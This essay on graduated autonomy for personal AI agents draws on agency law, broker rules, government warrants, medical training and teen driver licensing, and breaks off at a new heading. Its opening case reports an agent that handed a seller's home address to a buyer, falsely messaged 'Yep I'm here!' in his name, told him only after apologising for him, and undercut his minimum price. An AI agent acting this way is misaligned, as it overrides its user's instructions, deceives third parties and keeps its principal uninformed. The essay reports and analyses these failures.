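# Letting personal AI agents act without case-by-case approval: the safety case for graduated autonomy

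## What a personal AI agent may do without asking

A personal AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for one user, such as buying, booking or messaging, through accounts the user has given it access to. It runs the same kind of language model as an ordinary chatbot, but in a loop, so instead of stopping after one answer it can look something up, act on what it finds and keep going while its user is at work or asleep. Meta announced an agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). OpenAI has since released "always on" helpers called dots, and in November Google updated its Gemini assistant so it can make payments.

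Every maker of a personal AI agent has to decide which actions need the user's approval each time. One option is to require approval for every action that matters. Another is graduated autonomy, in which the agent starts with narrow authority, and the maker or user widens it for each kind of task as evidence accumulates and narrows it again if performance falls. A third is to delegate broadly from the start and compensate people when something goes wrong. A keyboard sale in Toronto in September 2026 is a useful first case because the seller published his screenshots and later went through the logs with Meta.

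### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, who makes consumer technology videos, listed a Logitech MX Keys Mini keyboard on Facebook Marketplace for CA$15, according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*. As an experiment, he let Muse run his listings for the day.

During setup, Robb entered his home address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies to buyers (Arntz, 2026, *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*). Muse had offered him a one-time or a lasting permission, and he tapped "Allow Always". SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, a Czech account written after the log review, describes most clearly what that covered. The permission let Muse keep sending messages in Robb's name from a prepared template that included the pickup address. Robb assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting any offer.

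Muse accepted what Robb later called a lowball price and sent the buyer the address. The buyer said he would try to come that night, and later settled on between 8 and 10 pm. He reached the building at about 9:15 and sent several messages and a photo of the entrance, but nobody came down. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", though Robb was not there. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent the buyer an apology from Robb's account, and told Robb what had happened only after that.

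TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes the message Robb received, which opened with "Bad news on the MX Keys Mini pickup" and included an admission that the automatic reply had made things worse. Robb told the agent, Muse, never to agree to a pickup without checking with him, and it accepted the rule a day late.

Robb posted the story on 27 September. David Singleton of the Muse team replied publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate, and that in similar reports Meta had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb disputed this, saying Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was already outside. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) records the exchange. After the log review, Robb accepted that the disclosure of his address resulted from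 the permission he had granted. Meta said the review had found no breach of his privacy settings and, by Robb's account, promised to explain the scope of that permission more clearly.

So it seems that both of them were right. Muse had permission to send the messages, and Robb had never agreed to the sale.

Another error has attracted less attention. *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Muse apparently suggested Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set for a different item. Meta acknowledged this one as the agent's mistake. In the keyboard sale, the agent stayed within a permission that was wider than Robb realised, but here it went against an instruction. The difference matters because better wording on the "Allow Always" button might have prevented the pickup, but would not have stopped the agent from undercutting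 Robb's minimum.

The consequences were mild. Robb and the buyer sorted out the misunderstanding, and the buyer came back and bought something else. Robb disconnected Muse from most of his apps but told the AP he would consider turning it back on. He also pointed out that it could have gone much worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

### Permission for a task and approval of an act

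When Robb tapped "Allow Always", he gave permission for a task before there was a buyer, an offer or an appointment. A person can approve a specific act only later, once there is a particular price, stranger and time to accept or refuse. A log will record either one as consent, which is probably why Singleton and Robb could look at the same events and disagree about whether Muse had asked.

The two arrangements are usually called standing permission and per-action approval. A standing permission is a single grant, such as "always allow", that covers all later acts of a kind. Under per-action approval, the agent must get the user's yes before each act. How much a standing permission allows depends on how broadly the kind is defined. In the keyboard sale, Robb's permission covered all Marketplace messages, so one tap allowed acts with very different stakes. A message can answer a question about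 the key layout, but it can also give out a home address, accept an offer, arrange a meeting or state something false.

It is better to sort them by consequence. An act is consequential if it spends money, binds the user, reveals private information or cannot easily be undone. Sending the address qualifies because it revealed private information and could not be taken back. Accepting the offer qualifies because it committed Robb to a price, at least as the buyer saw it. "Yep I'm here!" is harder to classify. It spent nothing, promised little and revealed no secret, and it would have been harmless if Robb had been home. Because he wasn't, it kept a man waiting outside a locked building and may well have hurt Robb's rating. Whether an act is consequential can depend on facts the software can't access, such as whether the seller is at home.

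Meta's guidance uses a coarser division. According to Infobae's *Cómo usar un agente de IA para comprar sin perder el control* (2026), it separates read actions, such as looking at a calendar, from write actions, such as sending a message or buying something. This is a sensible starting point, since a user can stop a price comparison halfway through but cannot recall an email. However, it puts a remark about key layout and a home address in the same category. Reading also carries risks. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the AP that withdrawing an agent's access later does not take back the data it has already seen.

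Users also, oddly, have less protection when selling, as Robb was, than when buying. In *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), Meta commits to asking for approval of every purchase. Agreeing to sell something binds the user in much the same way as agreeing to buy it, but on Marketplace an agreement to sell is sent as a chat message, which the user can allow in advance.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a second safeguard, a separate agent called the Sentinel, which runs on the same cloud machine as Muse and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. The Sentinel compares Muse's actions with the permissions the user has granted. This should help when Muse exceeds its permissions, but it would presumably let the message through if the permission itself is too broad, as Robb's was.

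One alternative to both arrangements is a mandate, a recorded instruction that states what the agent may do and the limits on price, seller, item and time. Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026) describes an agent in Britain that bought nine mini margherita pizzas from Papa John's under a mandate in November 2026. The order was part of a sandbox, a supervised trial of new services, run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. Lloyds Bank and the payment firm TrueLayer took part. The mandate, agreed with Lloyds, set a maximum spend per transaction and per month, and the agent never received the customer's security details.

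Robb's minimum price was also a limit, but as far as anyone has reported it existed only as an instruction to the agent, and the agent got it wrong. A spending cap agreed with a bank should be more reliable, because the bank can refuse a payment even if the agent misunderstands the limit. But a cap only limits spending, so it can't enforce an instruction such as "don't tell people where I live".

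### Five roles for the user

Approval and standing permission are two points on a longer scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out the full scale, sorting agents by the user's role. The five roles, from most involved to least, are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

As an operator, the user does the shopping and calls on the agent for help. She finds two models, asks the agent which is quieter, picks one and places the order herself.

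A collaborator shares the work with the agent. The agent draws up a shortlist while she measures the gap under the counter. She strikes out two machines that won't fit, and the agent fills the basket. Either can take over a step from the other at any point.

As a consultant, she leaves the planning and buying to the agent. It asks her about things only she knows, such as whether a quieter machine is worth another £60 and whether someone can be home on Thursday.

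The agent contacts its approver only when it gets stuck or needs permission for an action. When buying a machine, for example, it chooses the model, the shop and the delivery slot, then stops at the checkout and shows her the total. It pays only once she approves.

The observer gets a dishwasher. She can read the log and hit a stop button, but the agent does not wait for her.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent stop for approval at every checkout, or let a poor one run unsupervised. A better model therefore does not by itself determine what role the user should have.

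The roles also explain Robb's surprise. He thought he was an approver, but "Allow Always" had made him an observer for Marketplace messages. Even as an observer he saw little, since he learned of the deal only after it had collapsed. If he had asked Muse to buy a keyboard that afternoon, he would have been the approver for that purchase. A person can hold several of these roles with one agent on the same day, so calling a whole product "autonomous" or "supervised" does not tell its user very much.

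### What current products ask about

Muse starts on a middle setting, "ask for some actions", according to Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*. On this setting, the agent is meant to ask where consent matters and proceed alone where the risk is low. Users who don't trust it to tell the difference can switch to "always ask". In the wording reported by Starry Hope's *Meta Muse on Omarchy Linux as a Web App* (2026), the default for connected apps is that Muse asks before actions that may share the user's information or make important changes. Websites have a separate setting, which also defaults to the looser choice.

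By that wording, Muse should ask before giving out a home address. But according to Infobae, the user can respond to each request by allowing the step once, for that task, for that site or always, or by refusing it. A user who picks "always" approves all later requests in advance, including ones they never imagined.

Accounts differ on whether an agent may also spend money without asking. Infobae warns that "always allow" is the riskiest choice for payments, because the assistant stops asking. But Meta's UK announcement says Muse needs approval for every purchase, and Meta is the better source on its own product. The warning seems to fit Gemini more closely. Gemini asks before it presses "Buy", but Google lets users mark trusted routine tasks, such as adding cereal to a cart, as always allowed. Infobae reports that Google does not recommend this setting for payments but does not block it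 either. Gemini's purchase confirmation therefore looks like a default that users can waive, whereas Muse's is fixed.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets users decide more of what an agent may do without asking. Its *trustworthy agents* describes a setting for each action, which can be "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user can let Claude read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends invitations.

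| Agent | When it asks | What the user can change | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Muse | By default, before purchases, emails and other acts that may share information or make important changes | Can tighten to "always ask"; can let acts other than purchases run without asking | Meta, Starry Hope |
| Google Gemini | Before pressing "Buy" | Can set a spending cap; can mark tasks "always allow", apparently including payments | Infobae |
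| Anthropic's Claude | According to the setting for each action | Can set each action to always allow, needs approval or block | Anthropic |

How the agent pays is separate from whether it asks first. Muse can check out with Link, a wallet from the payment company Stripe that generates a one-time card number for each purchase. This protects against theft by keeping the real card number from the shop, but Meta does not present it as a limit on what the agent may spend. Gemini's spending cap is closer to the pizza mandate, since the user sets it before the agent starts and Google says it designed Gemini not to exceed it. Meta says in its help centre that the user is responsible if a purchase goes wrong.

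A lot of people now have these settings on their phones. Muse reportedly had 3 million downloads in its first week, a figure Arntz repeats from the Guardian. That figure doesn't show how many people have let an agent spend their money, because it includes anyone who installed Muse just to tidy an inbox. In Britain, Muse's retail partners include Sainsbury's, Argos and Ocado, but Amazon has blocked it from shopping on its site. The nine pizzas were the first purchase by an AI agent in the UK made without a card.

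### What a safety case would have to show

Each of these defaults reflects a judgement that some acts are safe enough to take without approval. Engineers in older industries have to write such judgements down in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain has required the operators of offshore oil installations to produce one since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion.

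A document like that should make a claim about as narrow as "Muse may answer Marketplace buyers from a template without asking the seller." "Muse is safe" would be far too loose. To support the narrower claim, Meta would want to know how often Muse accepts an offer below the seller's minimum, how often it gives an address to someone the seller has not agreed to meet, and whether sellers who tapped "Allow Always" can say a week later what they allowed. Robb's experience shows that each of these failures can happen, but it is one man's story about a product with millions of downloads, so it cannot show how often they do.

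Some evidence of this kind could come from supervised trials. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said the regulator had suggested testing Muse in the sandbox that later hosted the pizza order, but Meta declined. He also said that such tests normally take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the FCA about its launch only the month before. Meta says it has engaged constructively with regulators. For now, it advises new users to start with low-risk tasks until they know how the agent behaves, so each user has to gather the evidence alone.

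## How human professionals are given authority to act alone

Before a junior doctor drains fluid from a patient's lung without help, the hospital has decided that the doctor is ready. The patient doesn't have to judge this herself, and a senior doctor will have to explain the decision if it goes wrong. Brokerage firms, government departments and licensing offices make similar decisions about brokers, buyers and new drivers. For doctors and drivers, there is some decent evidence on whether these arrangements work.

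### The law of agency

Brokers and government buyers spend other people's money, so the general law of agency is the place to start. In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. American courts often rely on the Restatement of Agency, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, for the rules. English law is broadly similar.

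Actual authority is what the principal has given the agent. It covers what the principal spelled out and what the agent can reasonably infer, so a café manager can order milk without asking the owner. Apparent authority depends on what outsiders can see. Suppose the owner privately tells the manager not to spend more than £500 at a time, and he orders a £2,000 coffee machine from a supplier who doesn't know about the limit. If café managers normally buy such machines, the supplier can probably hold the owner to the deal. The owner can then pursue the manager for her loss, because he broke his instructions.

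A private limit therefore does little to protect the principal against outsiders. Robb assumed that Muse would check with him before accepting an offer, which was an extreme case of a private limit because neither Muse nor the buyer knew about it.

An agent also owes the principal loyalty, which means acting for her benefit rather than his own. The café manager can't take a commission from the coffee supplier unless the owner knows and agrees. An agent owes the principal care as well, meaning the competence and diligence that people in his line of work normally show. The two duties address different failures, since a manager can be loyal but bad at ordering, or skilled but corrupt.

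A principal is legally responsible for much of what her agent does. Contracts he makes with actual or apparent authority bind her. If he is her employee, she is also liable for injuries he negligently causes in the course of his job, even if she did nothing wrong. She is usually not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but she may be liable in either case if she chose someone plainly unsuitable. The agent remains liable for his own negligence, so a delivery driver who negligently runs someone over is liable along with his employer.

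A principal can normally withdraw an agent's authority at any time. But she also has to inform outsiders, because a supplier who has dealt with the agent may keep relying on the agent's apparent authority until someone tells him it has ended.

### Brokers who trade without calling first

An ordinary broker carries out the customer's orders, but a broker managing a discretionary account decides what to buy and trades without calling the customer first. Of the human arrangements described here, a discretionary account is probably the closest to a personal AI agent with access to a payment card.

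The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, sets the conditions for discretionary trading in *3260. Discretionary Accounts*. The customer must first authorise a named individual in writing, and the firm must then accept the account in writing. A designated person at the firm must approve each discretionary order promptly in writing, and often review the account for trades that are too large or too frequent for the customer's finances. Brokers on commission have a motive to overtrade because they earn money on each trade whether or not the customer does.

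So someone other than the customer still approves every order. The requirement applies to orders the broker has "entered", so the approval can apparently come after the trade. The debate about AI agents tends to overlook this compromise, in which nobody interrupts the customer and a second person sees every trade soon enough to notice a pattern, though perhaps too late to stop the first bad one.

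As a narrow exception, a broker needs no written authorisation when he chooses only the time and price of a trade. If a customer says "buy 200 shares of Ford today, whenever the price looks good", she has chosen the company and the amount, so the broker need only record on the order ticket that he used discretion. If she says "buy me some shares in a car maker", he is choosing the company, and he needs the full paperwork.

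The broker's discretion over time and price also ends at the close of the business day, unless the customer signs and dates a specific instruction extending it. Institutional investors can leave such orders open for longer. Other customers therefore have to make a deliberate effort to give lasting permission. On Muse, by contrast, Robb chose "Allow Always" with a single tap, the same effort a one-time permission would have taken.

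The rule allows a firm to treat a customer's silence as consent in one case, when it moves customers in bulk from one money market fund to another, for instance after a merger. The firm must first send a letter comparing the funds' fees and objectives, then wait at least 30 days for a reply.

FINRA rules other than Rule 3260 require brokers to pass qualifying exams, and ordinary agency law lets the customer withdraw her authorisation. Rule 3260 itself does not cover the broker's competence or how the customer ends the arrangement.

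### Government buyers and their warrants

Under agency law, apparent authority can bind a principal, but it does not generally bind the US government. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court rejected a claim by Idaho farmers for a ruined wheat crop. A local committee had told them that the insurance covered the whole crop, but federal regulations excluded the reseeded fields, and the committee had no power to change that.

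The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Career Development, Contracting Authority, and Responsibilities* allows only contracting officers to sign contracts on the government's behalf, and they can bind it only within the authority their superiors have delegated to them. Anyone selling to the government therefore needs to know what an official may sign. Contracting officers receive their limits in writing, and the agency must make those limits readily available to the public.

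The written appointment is a certificate, which officials usually call a warrant. A Department of Health and Human Services rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the certificate to state the largest contract the officer may sign, such as $1 million or "unlimited", and any other restrictions. To raise the limit, the department issues a revised certificate.

The appointing official chooses a contracting officer by weighing the complexity and value of the purchases against the candidate's experience, training, judgement and reputation. Under the DoD's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 1*, an officer who signs contracts above the simplified purchasing threshold needs two years of contracting experience, a bachelor's degree and the required courses, with some exemptions. The Federal Acquisition Regulation also encourages agencies to let ordinary staff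 make very small purchases of things they will use themselves. These staff need a written appointment but no certificate.

A government contracting officer can also appoint a representative who monitors a contractor's work but has no authority to change the price, quantity, quality or delivery terms. The representative can't pass the role to anyone else, and the appointment letter must warn them that they may be personally liable for unauthorised acts.

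If an official makes a deal without the authority to do so, a more senior official can ratify it, which means approving it after the fact. The conditions are fairly demanding. Among other things, the government must have received some benefit or be about to, the price must be fair, the contract must be one that an authorized officer could have made, and the money must have been available at the time. Agencies may not use ratification in a way that encourages staff to make deals first and seek approval later.

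An agency normally ends an appointment by letter, for reasons such as unsatisfactory performance. Termination is never retroactive, so contracts the officer validly signed beforehand still stand.

Under an older text of the regulation, the government accepts this much independence because trying to eliminate all risk would cost taxpayers too much. It will instead "accept and manage the risk" of letting local officials use their professional judgement. This text is attached to *FAR Class Deviation (Number 25-04) for FAR Part 1*, a memo by the chief procurement officer of the Department of Homeland Security, Courtney (2025). The wording of these rules is now changing. The Pentagon has used a rewritten version of this part of the regulation since February 2026, and formal proposals covering it followed in June, as Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) describes.

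### Doctors in training

A warrant limits an official by amount, but a single limit wouldn't work in medicine, because a trainee may be excellent at admitting patients with pneumonia and unsafe at inserting a central line. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, proposed deciding about each task separately. *Nuts and Bolts of Entrustable Professional Activities* (ten Cate, 2013) presents the idea as a way for teaching staff to decide how much supervision a trainee needs.

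The guide *Curriculum development for the workplace using entrustable professional activities* defines an entrustable professional activity as a unit of professional work that a supervisor can hand over to a learner who has become competent enough. Leading a ward round is an example. Educators already had lists of competencies, such as communication and medical knowledge. Drawing on the literature, *Curated Collections for Clinician Educators* explains that competencies describe the learner, while entrustable professional activities describe the work. Leading a ward round requires several competencies at once, and a trainee who scores well on each separately can still do it badly.

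For each activity, the supervisor places the trainee on a five-level scale. *Bridging the gap* gives the middle of the scale, and *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments* gives the two ends:

1. The trainee may be present but may not perform the activity.
2. The trainee performs it under direct, full supervision.
3. The trainee performs it alone, and the supervisor comes when needed.
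4. The trainee performs it unsupervised.
5. The trainee may supervise more junior learners in it.

One person can be at several levels of supervision at once, depending on the activity. A chart in conference slides by ten Cate shows one trainee crossing the threshold for unsupervised practice at different times for different activities. The chart also marks a "loss of trust", so a trainee can move down as well as up.

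Supervisors use this scale to make two sorts of decision. Many are informal and made during the working day. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a supervisor who might let a senior student take a history alone from a 29-year-old woman with a cough and report back. If the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain, the supervisor might want to be in the room. The student is equally skilled in both cases, and the only difference is how much harm missing something could do.

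Formal decisions, which let a trainee do an activity at a given level from then on, need more evidence. *Entrustment as Assessment* recommends combining sources such as short observations, feedback from colleagues, and tests of knowledge and skill. It also calls for regulators, insurers and patients to accept that a doctor still in training can bear full responsibility for specific tasks.

Medicine has no agreed standard for how much evidence a supervisor needs before handing a task to a trainee. *Ward rounds in internal medicine*, which tested a checklist for observing trainees, found no gold standard for when to hand over a task, and its own checklist sets no clear thresholds between the five levels. According to *Micromanagement During Clinical Supervision*, trainees in surveys also generally want less supervision than senior doctors want to give.

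The scale may be too coarse where new doctors need it most. *Bridging the gap* studied first-year doctors in an emergency department and proposed three finer steps between levels 2 and 3. In that setting a first-year doctor must have supervision at all times, so she may not reach level 4 by the end of the year however good she is. Such a flat rule overrides the individual judgement the scale is meant to support, but the hospital presumably thinks the rule's benefits outweigh the lost flexibility.

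### Whether closer supervision prevents medical errors

The best test of closer supervision is a randomised trial at a large teaching hospital. In *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors*, Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018) recruited 22 attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for a ward team. Each attending provided both standard and increased supervision, in random order, which helps to separate the effect of supervision from differences between doctors. The trial covered 1,259 patients and 5,772 patient-days over nine months.

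Attendings supervised the trainees in both arrangements that Finn and colleagues studied. Under standard supervision, attendings directly supervised work with new patients and met with the trainees later in the day to discuss patients already on the ward. Under increased supervision, they also joined the morning rounds for those existing patients.

The medical error rate was 107.6 per 1,000 patient-days under standard supervision and 91.1 under increased supervision. This difference of about 15% was not statistically significant (P = 0.21), but the trial was too small to estimate the effect precisely. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the two groups as independent, gives a range from about 40% fewer errors with increased supervision to about 10% more. The trial therefore does not prove that supervision makes no difference.

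The study's evidence on the drawbacks of closer supervision is clearer. Interns, doctors in their first year of training, spoke for 55 minutes of a round when an attending was present and 64 minutes when one was not. Of the more senior trainees, 58% felt autonomous with an attending there, against 97% without. Rounds took the same time either way. All of the attendings rated the quality of care as good when they took part, compared with 80% when they did not, so they thought more highly of the extra supervision than the difference in errors justified.

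*A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure* reports a similar result from a smaller comparison. A Los Angeles hospital split some of its ward teams so that each attending had two or three trainees instead of five. Length of stay, readmissions and deaths did not differ, although doctors on the smaller teams rated the teaching and their working lives more highly. Only 184 patients went to the smaller teams, compared with 990 to the standard ones, so the study could easily have missed a difference in an outcome as uncommon as death.

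More independence seems to become harmful at some point. *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department* retrospectively compared patient outcomes in three Taiwanese hospitals by how long a trainee had worked on a patient before the senior doctor stepped in. Patients who waited between 30 minutes and two hours for the senior doctor fared no worse than those who waited less than 30 minutes. Beyond two hours, return visits and costs were higher. The patients weren't randomly assigned, and a two-hour gap may just reflect a very busy night, but the pattern is consistent with the case for gradual independence.

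Supervision also doesn't make a beginner's care equal to an expert's. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* found medication errors in about 0.1% of surgical cases at one hospital. The risk was markedly higher when a supervised trainee gave the anaesthetic than when an attending did. The study relied on staff to report errors, and it can't show how trainees would have done unsupervised.

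Together, the hospital studies give moderate support for reducing supervision once a trainee has shown some ability. None of them compared task-by-task entrustment with an older, looser system, so they provide little evidence on whether it is better.

### New drivers

American states used to let many teenagers go from a learner's permit to unrestricted driving almost at once. From 1996 to 2007, 43 states adopted graduated driver licensing, which the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Nationwide Review of Graduated Driver Licensing* (2007) describes as phasing in privileges as the driver gains experience. A learner typically drives with an adult in the car at first, then drives alone but not late at night or with a car full of friends, and finally gets a full licence.

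Graduated licensing has an intermediate stage because passing the test doesn't make a driver safe. Shults, Olsen and Williams (2015) note in *Driving Among High School Students* that drivers of every age have their highest crash risk in the first months of driving alone. Months of uneventful driving beside a parent are therefore weak evidence of how safely a teenager will drive alone, so the intermediate stage keeps the stakes lower when unsupervised driving begins.

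*Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers*, an early study, compared US states and found that laws rated "good" were associated with a 30% lower fatal crash rate among 15- to 17-year-olds than laws rated "poor". But it left out drivers aged 18 and older, who are no longer restricted in most states.

Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall also studied older teenagers. Their study, whose abstract appears in the State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report on 16-to-19-Year-Old Drivers* (2011), covered fatal crashes in all 50 states and Washington, DC, from 1986 to 2007. They compared periods when a state restricted both night driving and passengers with periods when it had none of the main elements of graduated licensing. They adjusted for influences including unemployment, drink-driving laws and the crash rates of adult drivers.

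| Age | Change in fatal crash rate under stronger programmes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26% lower | 35% lower to 16% lower |
| 17 | 9% lower | 17% lower to 1% higher |
| 18 | 12% higher | 1% higher to 23% higher |
| 19 | 5% higher | 2% lower to 13% higher |
| 16 to 19 combined | 3% lower | 8% lower to 3% higher |

In absolute numbers, the programmes' effects at 16 and 18 come close to cancelling. The percentage fall at 16 is much larger than the rise at 18, but 18-year-olds have many more fatal crashes to begin with. KBIA's *Fatal Car Crashes Drop for 16-Year-Olds, Rise for Older Teens* reports the study's estimates as 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds. A draft of the study in Masten's (2011) doctoral thesis, *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems*, put the net saving across all four ages at 437 over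 12 years. That means about three quarters of the crashes avoided among younger teenagers were only delayed. Because the interval for the combined estimate includes zero, there may have been no net saving.

Masten offers two possible explanations for the rise in crashes at 18. Some teenagers may wait until 18 to get a licence, because in most states they can then skip the stages. Others go through the stages but drive less while the restrictions last, so they reach 18 with less practice. In California, the share of 16-year-olds with a licence fell from 27% in 1986 to 14% in 2007. National licensing records are too unreliable to show whether the same thing happened everywhere.

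Later work fits the idea that skipping the stages is dangerous. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, followed 136,643 people who applied for licences between the ages of 16 and 24. Those who got a licence before 18, under the full set of rules, had fewer crashes in their first year than those who got one at 18, who had the highest crash rate of anyone under 25. The younger group also had mandatory driver education, and teenagers who choose to start early may differ from those who wait, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the staged licence.

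Masten's thesis also compared the separate parts of the programmes. Longer permit periods, night restrictions and passenger limits were each associated with fewer fatal crashes in at least one version. Requirements for a minimum number of supervised hours were not, and the best results were associated with having no required minimum. Practice is unlikely to be useless, so perhaps a legal minimum does little to change how much teenagers practise, or what they practise. The evidence for limits on exposure is better than the evidence for the hours requirement.

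This affects how far driving supports graduated autonomy in general. A restriction can reduce crashes by keeping people off the road, without making anyone a better driver. Masten's crash rates are per teenager in the population, not per mile driven, so they mix the effects of less driving and better driving. The fall at 16 is good evidence that limiting exposure works while it lasts, but there is much less evidence that the stages produce safer drivers afterwards.

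### Six parts the systems share

The four systems developed separately but share six parts, though some systems have only weak versions of some parts.

| Part | Trainee doctor | Broker with discretion | Contracting officer | New driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined scope | One activity at a time | A named person and a particular account | Contracts within the warrant | Driving under the conditions of the current stage |
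| Evidence of competence | Observation, tests, colleagues' feedback | Exams, under separate rules | Experience, education, courses | A permit period and a driving test |
| Limits on stakes | Closer supervision for riskier patients | No trading out of proportion to the customer's means | A maximum contract value | Limits on night driving and passengers |
| Supervision that thins out | From direct, to on demand, to none | Very little: the firm reviews every order | Larger warrants for more experienced officers | From an adult in the car to driving alone |
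| Personal answerability | Lawsuits and loss of licence | Lawsuits and professional discipline | Loss of appointment and possible discipline | Fines, prosecution and lawsuits |
| Revocation | Return to closer supervision | The customer withdraws authority | A letter ending the appointment | Suspension of the licence |

Brokerage is the clearest exception. Under Rule 3260, a firm must approve a broker's discretionary orders whether he has 30 years' experience or is new to the job. The rule guards mainly against disloyalty, and a long career is weaker evidence of loyalty than of skill. An experienced broker may even be harder to catch if he has learned exactly what his supervisor looks for.

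Limits on stakes also serve a different purpose from evidence of competence, because they cap the loss when someone's competence has been misjudged. A purchasing department, for example, can lose no more on any one contract than a new officer's warrant allows. The limit matters most just after a promotion, when the officer's only record comes from easier or supervised work.

None of the four promotes people by a measured error rate. Supervisors judge trainee doctors, appointing officials look at credentials, and teenagers mostly have to wait. One reason is that serious failures are too rare for an individual's record to contain many. Institutions partly make up for this by holding the person answerable afterwards. A doctor could lose her licence and her reputation, which gives her a reason to call for help even when nobody is checking. Software has neither, so the company or user behind it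 would have to be held answerable instead.

People most easily overrate revocation, which prevents further acts but does not undo earlier ones. Contracts that an officer validly signed before being dismissed still bind the government, and a café owner who fires her manager still has to pay for the coffee machine the manager ordered.

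## The case for a person approving every consequential act

Revoking an agent's permission doesn't undo what it has already done, so some people want a person to approve each consequential act beforehand. They would still let the software search and draft freely. Some of them build agents themselves. Andrew Lee founded the company behind Tasklet, an agent that automates office work. In CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* he advises against using agents for shopping yet, and his reason is personal: "I like to control where my money goes myself."

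### Risk and ceded control

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument that "the more control a user cedes, the more risks arise from the system". The paper is by four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

They begin with a scale of five levels. At the first level, the program only displays what the model writes. At the second, the model chooses between paths a developer has set, and at the third, it picks a tool and decides how to use it. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code. This scale sorts agents by what the software controls, whereas Feng, McDonald and Zhang sorted them by what the user does.

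The next premise is that language models make mistakes at every level, which still seems true of shopping. Visa tested 22 models from 12 labs on shopping tasks, and they failed nearly 43% of the tests, according to Infostart, a Hungarian news site. In just over half of the failures, the model recommended buying something that didn't meet the shopper's needs.

Autonomy also makes each mistake more harmful. If a chatbot misreads the date of a wedding, the user may notice when she reads the answer. A multi-step agent that makes the same mistake can book the flight, find a hotel for the same dates and email her manager about the days off. Mitchell and colleagues call these cascading errors, and they argue that an agent that writes its own code has no fixed boundary to contain them.

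Access adds to the danger, because an agent that can pay from a bank account can also empty it. An agent working through the same screens as its user can spend on a stored card without triggering any alert. In early 2025, the four researchers wrote that because of this risk, technology companies were holding back agents that buy on their own, but Amazon's Alexa for Shopping now buys a product automatically once its price falls to a level the user has set.

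Their last premise is that people are more likely to trust a system's mistakes if it is usually right. This complicates the case for widening an agent's authority as its record improves, because a good record may also lead people to stop checking.

Mitchell and colleagues examined how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy and accuracy. They found only growing risk for nine of them, and both risks and benefits for the other five, which include efficiency and helpfulness to the user. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that "semi-autonomous" systems, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of benefits and risks. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) took the same position five months later.

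They also answer people who want full autonomy. Some hope it will compensate for human error. Others expect any artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous by nature, and so think that rejecting full autonomy means giving up artificial general intelligence. The reply is that humans should still keep some control over any such system that is built.

The argument that risk rises with autonomy is sound, but it doesn't establish that a person should approve every action. Its evidence is a reading of research, news stories and product descriptions, with no measured error rates for agents at different levels of autonomy. Rising risk also doesn't determine how much autonomy is too much. Most people drive to work, for example, even though every mile adds risk.

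The researchers also define "fully autonomous" somewhat inconsistently. In one place they define it as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but the definition in their table of levels doesn't mention constraints. An agent that writes code inside a sealed virtual machine is fully autonomous by the table's definition but arguably not by the other. Under either definition, a shopping agent with a fixed set of tools is one level below what they oppose.

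This argument supports approving each purchase only if keeping control means being able to refuse a particular act before it happens. Mitchell and colleagues come close to saying this when they end by asking that people keep the ability to say "no". Their example is a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching and bomber crews ran to their stations. People discovered the mistake by comparing one warning system with another.

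### What a budget leaves undecided

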